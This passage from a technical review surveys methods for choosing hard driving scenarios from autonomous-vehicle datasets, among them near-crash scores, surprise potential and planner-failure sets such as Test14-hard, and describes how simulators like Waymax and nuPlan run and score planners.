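5. Add up the road users' totals, giving more weight to those near a road user whose motion Waymo wants predicted, and adjust for the number of road users in the scene.

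As in the previous section, the road users that Waymo wants predicted may not include the ego vehicle. The last step can therefore put a scenario at the top of the list because of a near miss between two other cars on the far side of a junction.

*ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) turned this procedure into an open-source toolkit, released in August 2026, that works on several datasets. Testers can count only the pairs that include the ego vehicle and weight road users by how close they are to that vehicle. The toolkit also gives extra weight to interactions with pedestrians and cyclists.

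The toolkit clips each measure at a threshold before adding it up, because some of the formulas have no upper limit. For example, the deceleration needed to avoid a crash grows without bound as the gap shrinks to zero, so one pair of nearly touching cars could outweigh everything else in the scene. Navarro and colleagues clip this deceleration at 20 m/s², about twice the hardest braking an ordinary car can manage. In their data, between 60% and 80% of the ego vehicle's pairs needed no braking, and under 5% reached the limit. SafeShift did not use thresholds because Stoler and colleagues wanted to avoid cut-offs chosen by hand.

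The weights come from the earlier work by Glasmacher and colleagues, who gave a headway of 1 s one point and set the other scores relative to that. In their table, headway scores 1 divided by its value in seconds and time to collision scores 2 divided by its value in seconds, each up to 2 points. Every 5 m/s² of braking needed scores one point. The car that was 10 m behind and 3 m/s faster gets 1.3 points for headway, 0.6 for time to collision and 0.09 for braking.

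The same table scores the left turn much lower. A crossing conflict scores 1 divided by the product of the difference and the sum of the two arrival times. The turn scores 0.10 points at the start and 0.44 when the ego vehicle's front reaches the crossing point. The third car, following at a steady and ordinary distance, scores 0.8. If a tester summed these scores, the routine part of the scene would count for more than the turn.

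Glasmacher and colleagues describe their scoring as subjective and checked it against human opinion. Twenty-four people with a background in automated driving and automotive engineering rated how interactive 20 traffic situations were, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score matched their average rating better than a count of the road users involved did. But the raters disagreed widely, with an average spread of 6.7 points per situation, and the score differed from them most on following manoeuvres and on conflicts still some way off. The study tested perceived interaction, not danger, in drone recordings of German junctions and a roundabout, whereas SafeShift applied the weights to American streets.

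The toolkit recalibrates the thresholds and weights for each dataset, using the spread of its values. This keeps one measure from dominating the others when traffic differs, but it also makes the scores relative to each dataset. A scenario in the top 10% of a calm dataset may be safer than an average one from a busy dataset.

Dividing by the number of road users may also push crowded scenes down the ranking, including any with a real near miss. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) made one test set from the 15% of Waymo scenarios with the highest danger scores, seen from the ego vehicle, and another from the 15% with the most road users irrelevant to the ego vehicle. The two sets overlapped by only 1%, against 8% expected by chance. This fits the earlier point that crowded scenes and dangerous scenes are different things, but an overlap so far below chance suggests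 that the adjustment also plays a part.

### Finding scenarios that were safe only because someone reacted

Measures computed from recorded tracks miss danger that a driver averted in time. Suppose the ego vehicle in the running example had waited, braking at 2 m/s² and stopping after 4 s, 4 m short of the crossing point, and the third driver had seen this and stopped too. Nothing in the tracks would look alarming.

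SafeShift and the toolkit look for such cases with a probe, which makes one road user continue at constant speed, like a distracted driver, instead of following its recorded motion, and then scores the scene again. If the third car in this example continued at 8 m/s from the moment the ego vehicle began to brake, the gap after t seconds would be 10 − t² metres. The car would hit the ego vehicle after 3.2 s while travelling 6.3 m/s faster, and the score would rise sharply.

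The toolkit applies the probe to the ego vehicle, then to each of the other vehicles. It compares the scores of the affected pairs before and after, discards any change below a set limit, and keeps the change that raised the score most. Navarro and colleagues ran it on 5,000 scenarios from each of three datasets.

| | Waymo | Argoverse 2 | nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each scenario | 9.1 s | 11.0 s | 6.0 s |
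| Vehicles in a typical scenario | 49.2 | 37.8 | 32.6 |
| Pedestrians in a typical scenario | 3.4 | 2.8 | 21.0 |
| Share where an unresponsive ego vehicle raised the score most | 34.4% | 28.3% | 19.7% |

In another 36% to 40% of the scenarios in each dataset, the score rose most when another road user failed to react. Waymo also had the most high scores before any probing, with some scenarios above 10, while the other two datasets had almost none that high.

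Navarro and colleagues suspect that Waymo's denser vehicle traffic explains its higher share for the ego vehicle. Scenario length may also explain some of the difference, because a nuPlan scenario lasted 6 s, which gives an unresponsive car less time to hit anything. The comparison shows how the datasets differ as supplied, but it doesn't establish that the streets in one are more dangerous.

The probe gave a positive result in 70% or more of the Waymo scenarios, so a positive result alone hardly narrows the search, and testers have to rank scenarios by how much the score rose. They should also check which vehicle was probed, because a scenario where the ego vehicle had to react tests whether a planner would do the same, while a planner can do little if the car behind had to react.

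A scenario can be easy even when the rise for the ego vehicle is large. A car that approaches a queue at 12 m/s will crash if its driver does nothing, but nearly every planner can stop for a queue. The probe shows that a reaction was necessary, but it doesn't show how hard the right one was to find.

The toolkit's probe also misses the danger in some decisions. When the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left, the probe sends it straight on at its earlier speed, so it never meets the oncoming car, but the dangerous mistake would have been to turn too soon. On a bend, a constant velocity would carry a car straight across the oncoming lane, creating a danger that neither an attentive nor a distracted driver would be likely to cause. SafeShift's probe follows the lane instead, which avoids this problem. Surprise potential, a measure covered in the next section, also changes what one vehicle does.

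Stoler and colleagues tested whether their ranking finds harder scenes. They set aside the top-scoring 20% of about 170,000 Waymo scenarios and trained two models to predict motion on the rest. For MTR, the better-known model, the rate at which predicted paths hit other road users rose from 0.044 on ordinary scenes to 0.100 on the set-aside ones. With a random split, the rate barely changed. When they ranked by recorded motion alone, without the probe, it rose from 0.041 to 0.088, so recorded motion accounted for most of the increase and the probe added a little.

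In ControlledShifts, scoring from the ego vehicle's point of view had a smaller effect. The average collision rate of five prediction models rose from 0.049 to 0.060, an increase of about 22%. The two projects counted collisions differently, so the effects aren't directly comparable. Both projects show that high-scoring scenes are harder to predict, but neither tested a planner.

SafeShift reports that the recorded road users "collided" at a rate of 0.005 in ordinary scenes and 0.017 in the top-scoring 20%. Real crashes are far rarer, so most of these are probably boxes that overlap because of small tracking errors. The score counts overlaps directly, so these errors would move the affected scenes up the ranking.

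### Counting the safe ways out

Ghodsi and colleagues had earlier taken a different approach, which measures how much choice the driver had left. They fix the tracks of everyone else and work out everywhere the ego vehicle could go:

1. From the ego vehicle's current position, speed and heading, find every position it could reach in the next time step within its limits of steering and acceleration, on a grid with cells 0.5 m apart.
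2. Discard the positions that are off the road or in collision with another road user.
3. Repeat from each remaining position until the scenario ends, keeping count of how many paths lead to each one.
4. Add up the counts at the end to get the number of safe paths.

They use this to compute several measures of difficulty, including the share of on-road paths that end in a collision, the least steering and braking that any safe path requires, and how narrow the safe paths get. For a scenario that ended in a crash, they also find the last moment when the crash could still have been avoided.

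A simplified version of the left turn shows what the count adds. In this version, the ego vehicle can switch at once to any of 24 constant speeds, from 0.5 to 12 m/s in steps of 0.5 m/s. The oncoming car is 4.5 m long and holds its speed, so it occupies the crossing point from 4.0 to 4.4 s. The ego vehicle hits it at 5, 5.5 or 6 m/s, gets through first at any higher speed, and passes behind at any lower speed. Only three of the 24 choices fail, although the recorded gap was under a second. Those three speeds correspond to a driver who starts the turn and then hesitates.

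The count depends heavily on the assumption that nobody else reacts. If the third car also keeps to its recorded 8 m/s, it runs into the ego vehicle at every speed of 4.5 m/s or less. This raises the number of failing choices from 3 to 12 out of 24, and waiting for the oncoming car no longer counts as safe, although a real driver behind would have braked. Ghodsi and colleagues also built a version in which the others can react, but it was slow and its memory use grew with every time step.

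The method was tested on 3-second scenarios from a recording of rush-hour traffic on Interstate 80 near San Francisco, and on simulated scenarios in which one or two cars deliberately hit the ego vehicle. The overall score, the sum of five measures, was slightly higher on average for the rush-hour traffic, because stop-and-go driving requires a lot of braking, which the two measures of effort counted as difficulty. The share of paths that ended in a collision was higher in the simulated attacks, as it should be, and is probably a better basis for ranking than the sum.

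Counting also identifies crashes that no planner could have avoided, which the tester should throw out. In the simulated attacks, Ghodsi and colleagues found that an ideal driver could have avoided more than 90% of the crashes by acting about 2 s beforehand.

### Where the rankings go wrong

Rankings by closeness tend to pick out people who drive close together on purpose. In heavy traffic, drivers expect each other to merge into gaps that would look alarming in light traffic. A practised merge and a careless one can have nearly the same tracks, and the measures do not include whether the other driver had made room. A tester could reduce the problem by also requiring a sharp change of speed or direction, which a planned merge usually lacks. However, this would exclude near misses in which nobody noticed the danger, such as when a car runs a red light and passes just behind the ego vehicle.

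Hazards hidden from the sensors don't affect the scores. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 12 m/s past a parked van with a child standing behind it. The sensors never detect the child, so the log has no track for the child and every measure comes out as safe. If the child had stepped out, a planner that slowed down for the van would have done much better than one that didn't. Navarro and colleagues say their toolkit doesn't yet describe hidden or noisy observations. To find such scenes, testers have to search by rule, for example for parked vans near crosswalks.

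Noise in the tracks makes safe situations look dangerous. If two cars stand 1 m apart in a queue, the 10 cm error described in the previous section gives the rear car a false speed of 1 m/s. Its time to collision is then 1 s, below the 1.5 s threshold for a conflict, although neither car moved. Glasmacher and colleagues examined the ten situations in one dataset with the highest "relevance" score, which combines interaction with rarity. Four of them resulted from false detections and false collisions. Among the ten most interactive situations, two were false collisions and two were true near misses.

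Clipping limits how much one false value can add, but the false value still gets the maximum. Measuring how long the danger lasted is more robust. Westhofen and colleagues describe time exposed time to collision, the total time a pair's time to collision is below a chosen threshold. The queue would score 0.1 s, while a driver who closed in on another car and braked late might score a second or more. Someone should still watch the top-ranked scenarios before using any list as a test set.

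### How well the measures predict crashes

The best evidence linking near misses to crashes is about places rather than individual moments. *PRISA* (2026) cites validation studies in which conflicts counted in simulated traffic correlated significantly with crash records at junctions with traffic lights. So a junction with many near misses tends to have more crashes. This doesn't show that, of two nine-second scenarios, the one with the smaller gap was more likely to end in a crash.

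The evidence suggests that scores for individual moments are more reliable when the times are short and the tracks are accurate. *HERMES* (2026) cites research in which time to collision became less reliable when it looked more than about two seconds ahead. The 3.3 s in the following example is beyond that range. *HERMES* also cites a comparison in which post-encroachment time performed better than time to collision on automatically produced tracks, though both did worse than on accurate ones. Waymo's tracks are labelled automatically, so this finding is directly relevant to rankings made from them.

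*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) criticizes formulas such as time to collision because they rest on simple assumptions about how people will move and nobody has calibrated their output against observed collisions. *PRISMA* (2023) partly addresses these problems by estimating the probability of a crash from how drivers behaved in recorded traffic. Its worked example covers only one car following another and leaves crossing conflicts, pedestrians and cyclists for future work.

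None of the five measures in the table accounts for how severe the crash would have been. Westhofen and colleagues quote a model in which the chance of a death in a two-car collision is roughly (Δv / 31.74)⁴, where Δv is the change in a car's speed during the impact in metres per second. That chance is about 1% at 10 m/s and 16% at 20 m/s. Two near misses with the same 0.94 s gap can therefore differ sixteenfold in the chance of a death had the cars collided, but a ranking by gap alone would treat them as equal.

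## Selecting scenarios with prediction models and planner failures

Near-crash scores depend on how close two road users came, whether or not either responded to the other. Testers can instead select scenarios with a prediction model, which can estimate how much road users affect each other, or with a planner, whose failures can show which scenarios are hard to drive.

### Surprise potential

In the running example, the oncoming driver might have braked if the ego vehicle had come up to the turn faster. If so, the two drivers are interacting. If the oncoming car would have kept to 12 m/s whatever the ego vehicle did, they are not. Nobody can rerun the street to find out, but a model that has learned to forecast traffic from recordings can estimate the answer. Ding and colleagues call this estimate surprise potential and define it as

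S = D(F(x), F(G(x)))

Here x is the recorded scenario. G edits the motion of one road user, in this case the ego vehicle. F forecasts the motion of all road users as a set of possible paths with probabilities. D measures the difference between the forecasts for the edited and original scenarios. A score near zero means that the edit barely changed the forecast for other road users.

Ding and colleagues tried several choices for each part, using nuScenes recordings cut into 5 s of history and 4 s of future. For G, they could:

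- leave the recording alone
- tell the model which path the road user went on to take
- tell it that the road user will hold its speed and direction, or will follow its lane at a constant speed
- tell it a future path that another model predicted
- delete the road user
- replace its future with a stock manoeuvre, such as a lane change taken from elsewhere in the dataset
- replace its recent past with a stock manoeuvre

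They kept only stock manoeuvres that stayed on the road and caused no collisions. They then compared forecasts from pairs of these treatments and got the best results when both treatments replaced the ego vehicle's past. In that case, the score measures how much the forecasts for other road users change as the ego vehicle's recent past changes. Editing the past generally worked better than editing the future. They suggest this may be because a model trained with access to a road user's future learns to rely on clues in that future and then predicts poorly when it is unusual.

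For F, a model that represents each road user relative to the others gave the largest gain, and one that describes the whole scene from a single reference point did worse.

The choice of D matters because a forecast contains several paths. Suppose the model gives the oncoming car a 51% chance of carrying on and a 49% chance of braking, and the two paths end 15 m apart. After the edit, the chances are 49% and 51%. The forecast has barely changed, but a D that compares only the most likely path before and after the edit gives a change of 15 m.

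Ding and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest cost of moving probability from one forecast to the other. Each share of probability costs the square of the distance it moves. In this example 2% moves 15 m, at a cost of 0.02 × 15² = 4.5. If the edit had raised the chance of braking from 10% to 70%, the cost would have been 0.6 × 15² = 135. (Both sums assume that each path is as uncertain after the edit as before.)

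### How well surprise potential matches human judgement

To check the scores, Ding and colleagues asked five people to compare 1,000 pairs of scenarios each and pick the more interactive one in each pair. Labelling every pair would have taken too long, so they trained a model on the answers and used it to rank the whole validation set. They then computed the rank correlation between this ranking and the one from surprise potential. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The best version of surprise potential had a correlation above 0.82. Replacing the Wasserstein distance with the simple measure lowered this to 0.71.

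None of the rules tested reached 0.3. The rules included the ego vehicle's top speed, the distance to the nearest road user, the number of road users within 5 m and time to collision.

The gap is large, but the comparison favours surprise potential in two ways. The 0.82 measures agreement with a model of the five labellers' choices. That model was built on motion prediction, so it may share some errors with surprise potential that simple rules don't have. The labellers also judged interaction, not danger, so a low correlation for time to collision doesn't mean it is poor at finding near misses.

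Ding and colleagues also tested two planners on the selected scenarios, one that held its lane and speed and one that planned with a motion-prediction model. They sorted the validation scenarios into five equal groups by surprise potential and measured the average time to collision in each. For both planners, it was shorter in the groups with higher scores. It would probably have been shorter for a human driver in those scenes too. They didn't count crashes, so the result is only indirect evidence that the planners drove worse there.

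This measure is useful to testers mainly because a scenario scores highly only if the ego vehicle's behaviour affects another road user. It therefore avoids the problem of labelled pairs that leave out the ego vehicle. It can also find a scene that the crossing count scored as zero, in which the ego vehicle waits for three oncoming cars and hasn't turned by the end of the clip. The model may forecast that those cars would have braked if the ego vehicle had been rolling forward.

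But surprise potential will tend to miss a car whose driver runs a red light without noticing anyone. Nothing the ego vehicle does changes that car's forecast, so the score stays low even if the ego vehicle has to brake hard. The results also depend on the prediction model. Ding and colleagues found that most of the scenes surprise potential wrongly ranked as interactive came from forecasts that changed a lot after small edits.

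### Errors of a constant-motion forecast

A test that needs much less computation uses a forecast that ignores the rest of the traffic. A Kalman filter estimates a road user's position and velocity from its noisy recent track and, in its simplest form, extends the motion in a straight line. *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* (2021) measures difficulty as the distance between this forecast and the road user's real position. *LongComp* (2025) averages these distances at 2, 4 and 6 s ahead.

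The test needs no map, no training and very little computing. It reliably discards cars that are parked or cruising along a straight road, which make up much of any archive.

The weakness of this measure is that a large error may have nothing to do with other road users. Suppose a car drives alone round a 90-degree left turn with a radius of 12 m, at a steady 6 m/s. The straight-line forecast is wrong by about 6 m after 2 s, 21 m after 4 s and 38 m after 6 s, an average of 21.5 m. Now suppose the oncoming driver in the running example slows from 12 to 9 m/s over one second to make room for the turning car, then holds that speed. The average error is then only 10.5 m. The measure therefore ranks the lone turn as about twice as hard, although it involves no other road users.

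A forecast that follows the lane would remove most of the error for the lone car. Ding and colleagues used such a forecast in one of their rules, which measured how far the ego vehicle strayed from driving along its lane at constant speed, but the rule's ranking still had a correlation below 0.3 with the human ranking. A constant-speed forecast also misses the speed changes drivers make for bends, traffic lights and speed bumps.

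A large forecast error doesn't guarantee that a scene is hard to predict. *FEND* (2023) reports that a neural network made smaller errors on the 1% of samples with the largest Kalman filter errors than on the next 4%. Forecast error is therefore useful for filtering out steady driving before a slower search, but it is a poor way to rank the scenarios with the largest errors.

### Scenarios that planners fail

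The most direct way to find scenarios that are hard to drive is to have a planner drive them. The best-known set made this way is Test14-hard, from *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They ran PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner called PDM earlier, on 100 scenarios of each of the 14 types in the 2023 nuPlan competition, and kept the 20 of each type on which it scored worst. For comparison, they also made Test14-random, with 20 scenarios of each type chosen at random. Others have reused this method, including *VLMPlanner* (2025), which builds two more sets, one from open-loop scores and one from closed-loop scores.

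Their own planner, PlanTF, learned by imitating human drivers. With replayed traffic, the scores out of 100 were:

| | Test14-random | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 90.1 | 65.1 |
| PlanTF | 86.5 | 72.7 |
| Recorded human path | 94.0 | 86.0 |

Cheng and colleagues concluded that rule-based planners struggle with rare situations and that PlanTF generalizes better. Their result is weak evidence for this, because they chose the scenarios in Test14-hard based on PDM-Closed's failures. With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed still scored higher than PlanTF on Test14-hard, 75 to 62. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that the rankings change again when a learned model controls the reactive traffic.

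A search for low scores collects hard scenes, but it also collects scenes where the recording, the map or the scoring rule is at fault. In the last row of the table, even the human driver's own path lost eight points on the hard set. Some of the loss came from the simulator's steering controller, which didn't follow the path exactly, but with perfect tracking the score still fell from 96.6 to 91.6.

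The filter in *NAVSIM*, described earlier, avoids much of this by dropping scenes that the human driver fails. It also drops scenes that a constant-speed planner passes. This too selects by a planner's failures, but it doesn't require knowing how well that planner drives. The filter mostly removed scenes of stationary cars and fast, straight driving. However, it also drops scenes where keeping the same speed is the right decision and an overcautious planner would brake. For example, it drops a scene where a pedestrian is standing at the kerb with no intention of crossing, so a planner that brakes hard for everyone at a kerb is not penalised.

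Anyone publishing such a filter should also publish the code that applied it. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) describes an attempt to check NAVSIM's training scenes against its stated rule. Of 103,288 scenes, 34 had a human score below the 0.8 limit on the most generous reading of the formula, and 364 did when scored with the released code. These violations were few, but outsiders couldn't trace their cause because the repository didn't include the code that generated the list.

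### Learning which scenarios are hard

Running a planner on every scenario in a large archive takes a lot of compute, and the result describes only that planner. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Waymo, addresses both problems by training a model to predict, from the recording alone, whether a planner would cause a collision or near miss. The training data came from simulations Waymo was already running to test several planners under development, and included 5,600 cases where a planner did cause one and 80,000 where none did. Because the cases came from different planners in different cities, the model's score should reflect the difficulty of the scene more than the quirks of any one planner.

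They used the scores to choose training cases for a new planner. (A curriculum is a plan for which cases a model trains on and when. "Zero-shot" means that they didn't adjust the difficulty model to the new planner.) The archive held more than 14,000 hours of driving in 10-second segments. In a random sample, about half the segments had nobody else moving, and in another quarter the others may have been too far away to matter.

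A planner trained on all the data collided in 1.46% of test segments, and a planner trained on a random tenth of the data collided in 1.50%. Planners trained on a tenth weighted towards hard segments collided in 1.17% to 1.25%, while training on the easiest tenth led to collisions in 4.15%. On easy segments, the two planners whose training data was weighted most heavily towards hard segments did no better than the random-tenth planner, and sometimes did worse.

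The new planner's collision rate rose with the difficulty score, although the model had not been trained on that planner. The planner also left the road and missed its route more often as the score rose, though the model was trained only on collisions and near misses. So planners share many of their hard cases, and one planner's failures can help predict which scenarios will be hard for another. The score does not account for how severe a collision would have been.

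### Why a planner's own failures make an unfair test

Suppose planners A and B are equally good, and a tester has 1,000 scenarios. In 100 of them, the ego vehicle turns left across oncoming traffic, and each planner has a 40% chance of failing. In the other 900, the chance is 4%. Which scenarios a planner fails depends on luck, such as whether it updates its plan just before or just after the oncoming car speeds up. On average, each planner fails 40 left turns and 36 other scenarios, or 76 in all.

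The tester now builds a hard set from the 76 scenarios A failed, so A scores 0% on it. B has a 40% chance of failing each of the 40 left turns and a 4% chance of failing each of the 36 other scenarios, so on average it fails about 17 and passes 77%, even though the two planners are equally good.

The set does contain harder scenarios. More than half are left turns, compared with a tenth of the archive, and B fails on it three times as often as overall. The tester can fairly use it to find B's weak points, but not to compare B with A. Test14-hard keeps the worst fifth of the scenarios, including some that PDM-Closed may have handled passably, so its bias is smaller but in the same direction.

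The same thing happens when a developer collects the failures of the current version and runs a new version on them. If the new version is no better, it will still pass about 59 of the 76 scenarios that the old version failed. It will also fail about 59 of the 924 scenarios that the old version passed, but the developer won't see this without running those too.

The bias comes partly from luck and partly from planners' lasting weaknesses. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAD-LAD* that many scenarios in current hard sets need little more than a lane change. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, and it works out its possible paths only once, at the start, so it gets stuck if something blocks them. A set built from its failures will contain many blocked lanes. A planner that changes lanes well but brakes late for cyclists would do well on that set, because few of the scenarios would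 test its braking for cyclists.

The clearest sign of this in the published scores comes from Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, who built sixteen planners from textbook methods. These are the scores with replayed traffic:

| | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 65.1 |
| Best textbook planner on Val14 | 90.0 | 75.3 |
| Textbook planner that searches for a path, then optimizes it | 81.6 | 65.6 |

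The planner in the last row is 11 points worse than PDM-Closed on ordinary scenarios and level with it on the hard ones. It may be unusually good in difficult situations, but a simpler explanation is the way the hard set was built. Look points out that the set consists of scenarios that are hard for PDM-Closed.

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) reports that PDM-Closed came first with 42% on interPlan, a hard set that wasn't drawn from that planner's failures. interPlan has different scenarios and competing planners, so the contrast isn't a clean test of the bias. The low score does show that a set can be very hard for a planner even when its failures weren't used to select the scenarios. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found signs of the same bias in language model tests, where questions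 written to defeat one model hurt that model's performance more than others'.

### Reducing the bias

Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck. If the tester in the example runs A ten times on every scenario and keeps those it fails at least three times, the set will have about 83 left turns and 6 other scenarios, compared with 40 and 36 from a single run. The runs used for selection are still biased, so the tester must run A again to get its score. On fresh runs, A and B would each fail about 38% of the set.

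This works only if something varies between runs. A planner with no randomness will do the same thing every time it faces replayed traffic, so the tester has to vary its starting position or speed slightly. Repeated runs are already common in scoring planners, though not in selecting scenarios. Cornelisse and colleagues ran each of their 200 interactive scenarios ten times. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses four runs for planners with some randomness, and averages them within each scenario before averaging over scenarios. The margin of error comes from resampling scenarios, because ten runs of one left turn give much less information about a planner than single runs of ten different left turns.

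Rerunning doesn't help with lasting weaknesses, because a planner that can't change lanes will fail in the same blocked lane every time. The remedy is to select with several reference planners that work in different ways, and to keep the scenarios that are hard for most of them. The reference planners should not be among the planners under comparison. Bronstein and colleagues followed the first part of this advice by pooling several planners under development.

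A held-out split separates the scenarios used to find out what is hard from those used for scoring. In the example, the tester could run A on half the archive, where it would fail about 20 of 50 left turns but only 18 of 450 other scenarios. The tester would then score both planners on the 50 left turns from the other half, which neither has driven, and each would fail about 20. Bronstein and colleagues separated their data by date, training the difficulty model on recordings made more than six months before those used to train the planner.

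Developers will tune their planners on any test scenarios they can see, so test sets also need protection from tuning. nuPlan's online leaderboard had closed by the time Cheng and colleagues wanted to use it, so they drew Test14-hard from the public test data, which anyone can run as often as they like. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) adds another validation set, Train14, which shares no scenarios with Val14, so that results don't depend on one familiar set.

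### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on what the tester wants to learn.

| Method | Prefer it when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | the test needs a particular manoeuvre, or others must be able to check the selection | events that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Near-crash scores | rules return too many matches and the tracks are accurate | tracking errors and harmless close driving |
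| Surprise potential | the test is about how the ego vehicle affects others, and a good prediction model is available | unstable forecasts, and road users who ignore the ego vehicle |
| Forecast error | a large archive needs a quick first cut | lone cars on bends |
| Planner failures | the aim is to find and fix one planner's faults | unfair comparisons with other planners |

Rules and near-crash scores select scenarios without using a planner, so they are safer for comparing planners. For example, the ranking that Cornelisse and colleagues report on their path-crossing set can't be the result of selecting the scenarios where one planner did worst. They note, however, that in some collisions on that set, a replayed car cut in so sharply that the ego vehicle could hardly have avoided it.

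## Running a planner against recorded traffic

Once a tester has chosen the scenarios, a simulator runs the planner through them and scores it. Simulators run planners in nearly the same way but score them differently, so a drive that scores well under one simulator's rule can get zero under another's.

### One run, step by step

Waymax, a simulator that Waymo's researchers built around the motion dataset, is a typical example. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), in *Waymax*, describe a run on a nine-second scenario, which goes like this:

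1. Load the map and the first second of every track.
2. Give the planner its view of the scene: the other road users' positions, headings and speeds relative to the ego vehicle, the traffic lights, the nearby parts of the map and the route.
3. Take the planner's output and use a vehicle model to work out where the ego vehicle will be a tenth of a second later.
4. Move everyone else to their next recorded position.
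5. Check whether the ego vehicle has hit anyone or left the road, and measure how far along its route it is.
6. Return to step 2, until 80 steps (8 s) have passed.

In the running example, suppose the planner decides to let the oncoming car go first and brakes at 2 m/s². After one step the ego vehicle has covered 0.79 m and slowed to 7.8 m/s, while the oncoming car has moved 1.2 m, as in the log. The planner then decides again from this new position. After 40 steps the ego vehicle has stopped 4 m short of the crossing point. In the log it was 12 m past that point by then, and the oncoming car and the third car still move as if it were there.

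The vehicle model in step 3 keeps the planner from moving the car in ways that no car could. The usual model, the kinematic bicycle model, treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel that never slip. The planner supplies an acceleration and a curvature, which is 1 divided by the turning radius. In each step, the heading changes by the curvature times the distance driven. At 8 m/s on a bend with a 12 m radius, the car moves 0.8 m and turns 3.8 degrees per step, so a quarter turn takes about 24 steps.

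Waymax also has a simpler model, in which the planner directly outputs the change in position and heading. This model suits pedestrians, but it lets a car make physically impossible moves. Fu and colleagues flag any move that needs more than 6 m/s² of acceleration or a turning radius under about 3.3 m. One of their planners, trained with this model to imitate human drivers, made at least one such move in 66% of its runs. Testers who use this model should check for such moves, because a car that can jump sideways will avoid collisions that a real one would not. PufferDrive, the simulator that Cornelisse and colleagues used, has a similar model but limits acceleration and braking to 8 m/s² and restricts sideways movement.

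Many planners output a path instead of an acceleration and a steering angle. In nuPlan's simulator, the planner outputs a path for the next eight seconds, and a separate controller computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow it. The car drives the first tenth of a second of that path, then the planner supplies a new one. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) notes that entrants in the 2023 competition could not tune this controller. This keeps the comparison fair, but some errors attributed to a planner may come from the controller.

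### Choosing a simulator

Most published tests on recorded traffic use one of five tools. Waymax, GPUDrive and PufferDrive were designed around Waymo's motion dataset. The nuPlan simulator comes with its own recordings from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore, which total 1,282 hours according to *Towards learning-based planning*. MetaDrive is a general driving simulator. Its companion tool, ScenarioNet, converts several public datasets, including Waymo's and nuPlan's, into one format that MetaDrive can replay.

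| | Recordings | Speed | Background traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymax | Waymo; others can be added | an 8 s run takes 0.06 s on a graphics processor and about 10 s on an ordinary one | replay, IDM or the user's own model |
| nuPlan | its own | up to 150 planner calls per scenario, with up to 1 s allowed for each | replay or IDM |
| MetaDrive with ScenarioNet | Waymo, nuPlan and others | not compiled for graphics processors | replay or reactive |
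| GPUDrive | Waymo | about a million agent steps per second | replay or planner-controlled |
| PufferDrive | Waymo | 390,000 steps per second | replay, IDM or copies of the planner |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car ahead. The path an IDM car follows depends on the tool. In Waymax, it follows its recorded path and changes only its speed. In nuPlan and PufferDrive, it follows the centre of its lane. If the recorded driver steered round a parked van, the Waymax car will do so too, while the nuPlan car will probably stop behind the van.

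The speeds in the table are not directly comparable. *GPUDrive* (2024) counts agent steps, so moving 50 road users forward by a tenth of a second counts as 50. At a million agent steps per second, a nine-second scene with 50 road users takes about 4.5 milliseconds. Waymax's figure is for a whole scenario run on its own, and running 16 together is faster. Fu and colleagues ran all 44,000 validation scenarios in under two minutes on eight GPUs, replaying the recorded driver's actions instead of running a planner.

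These simulator speeds hardly matter for testing, because the planner is usually the slow part. A planner that needs 0.1 s per decision takes 8 s per scenario, or about 22 hours for 10,000 scenarios run one at a time, however fast the simulator is. Simulator speed matters much more for training. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their planners for 20 billion steps in about 15 hours on a single graphics processor.

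The simulator's settings can also change what a scenario tests. In the PufferDrive setup that Cornelisse and colleagues used, the planner gets information about only the nearest 31 other road users within 50 m. In the running example, the oncoming car starts about 68 m away and the distance closes at 20 m/s, so the planner has no information about it for the first 0.9 s. By then the ego vehicle is less than 13 m from the crossing point. If a planner turns too late, this limit might be the reason. Anyone who moves a scenario from one simulator to another should check what information the planner gets at the start.

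Some simulators also end a run early. *Comfort by Construction* (2026), which tests planners in PufferDrive, removes a vehicle as soon as it collides, leaves the road or reaches its goal. A planner that hurries to its goal therefore spends less time in traffic than one that drives at a normal pace.

### Collisions, road departures and fault

The basic score is the collision rate, the share of runs in which the ego vehicle's box, seen from above, overlaps another road user's at some time step.

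Simulators differ more in how they define road departure. Waymax checks which side of the nearest road edge the vehicle is on. PufferDrive counts a departure when the vehicle's bounding box touches a road edge. nuPlan counts one when the vehicle leaves the area that the map marks as lanes, intersections or parking. A car that clips a kerb with one wheel could pass one of these checks and fail another, so road-departure rates from different simulators aren't directly comparable.

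A plain collision count would penalise the waiting planner in the running example, because the replayed third car runs into it from behind after 3.2 s. Most benchmarks therefore count only at-fault collisions. Under nuPlan's rule, as Dauner and colleagues set it out, a collision is at-fault in three cases:

- The ego vehicle hits something stationary.
- The front of the ego vehicle hits a moving road user.
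- The side of the ego vehicle and a moving road user collide while the ego vehicle is in an intersection or in more than one lane.

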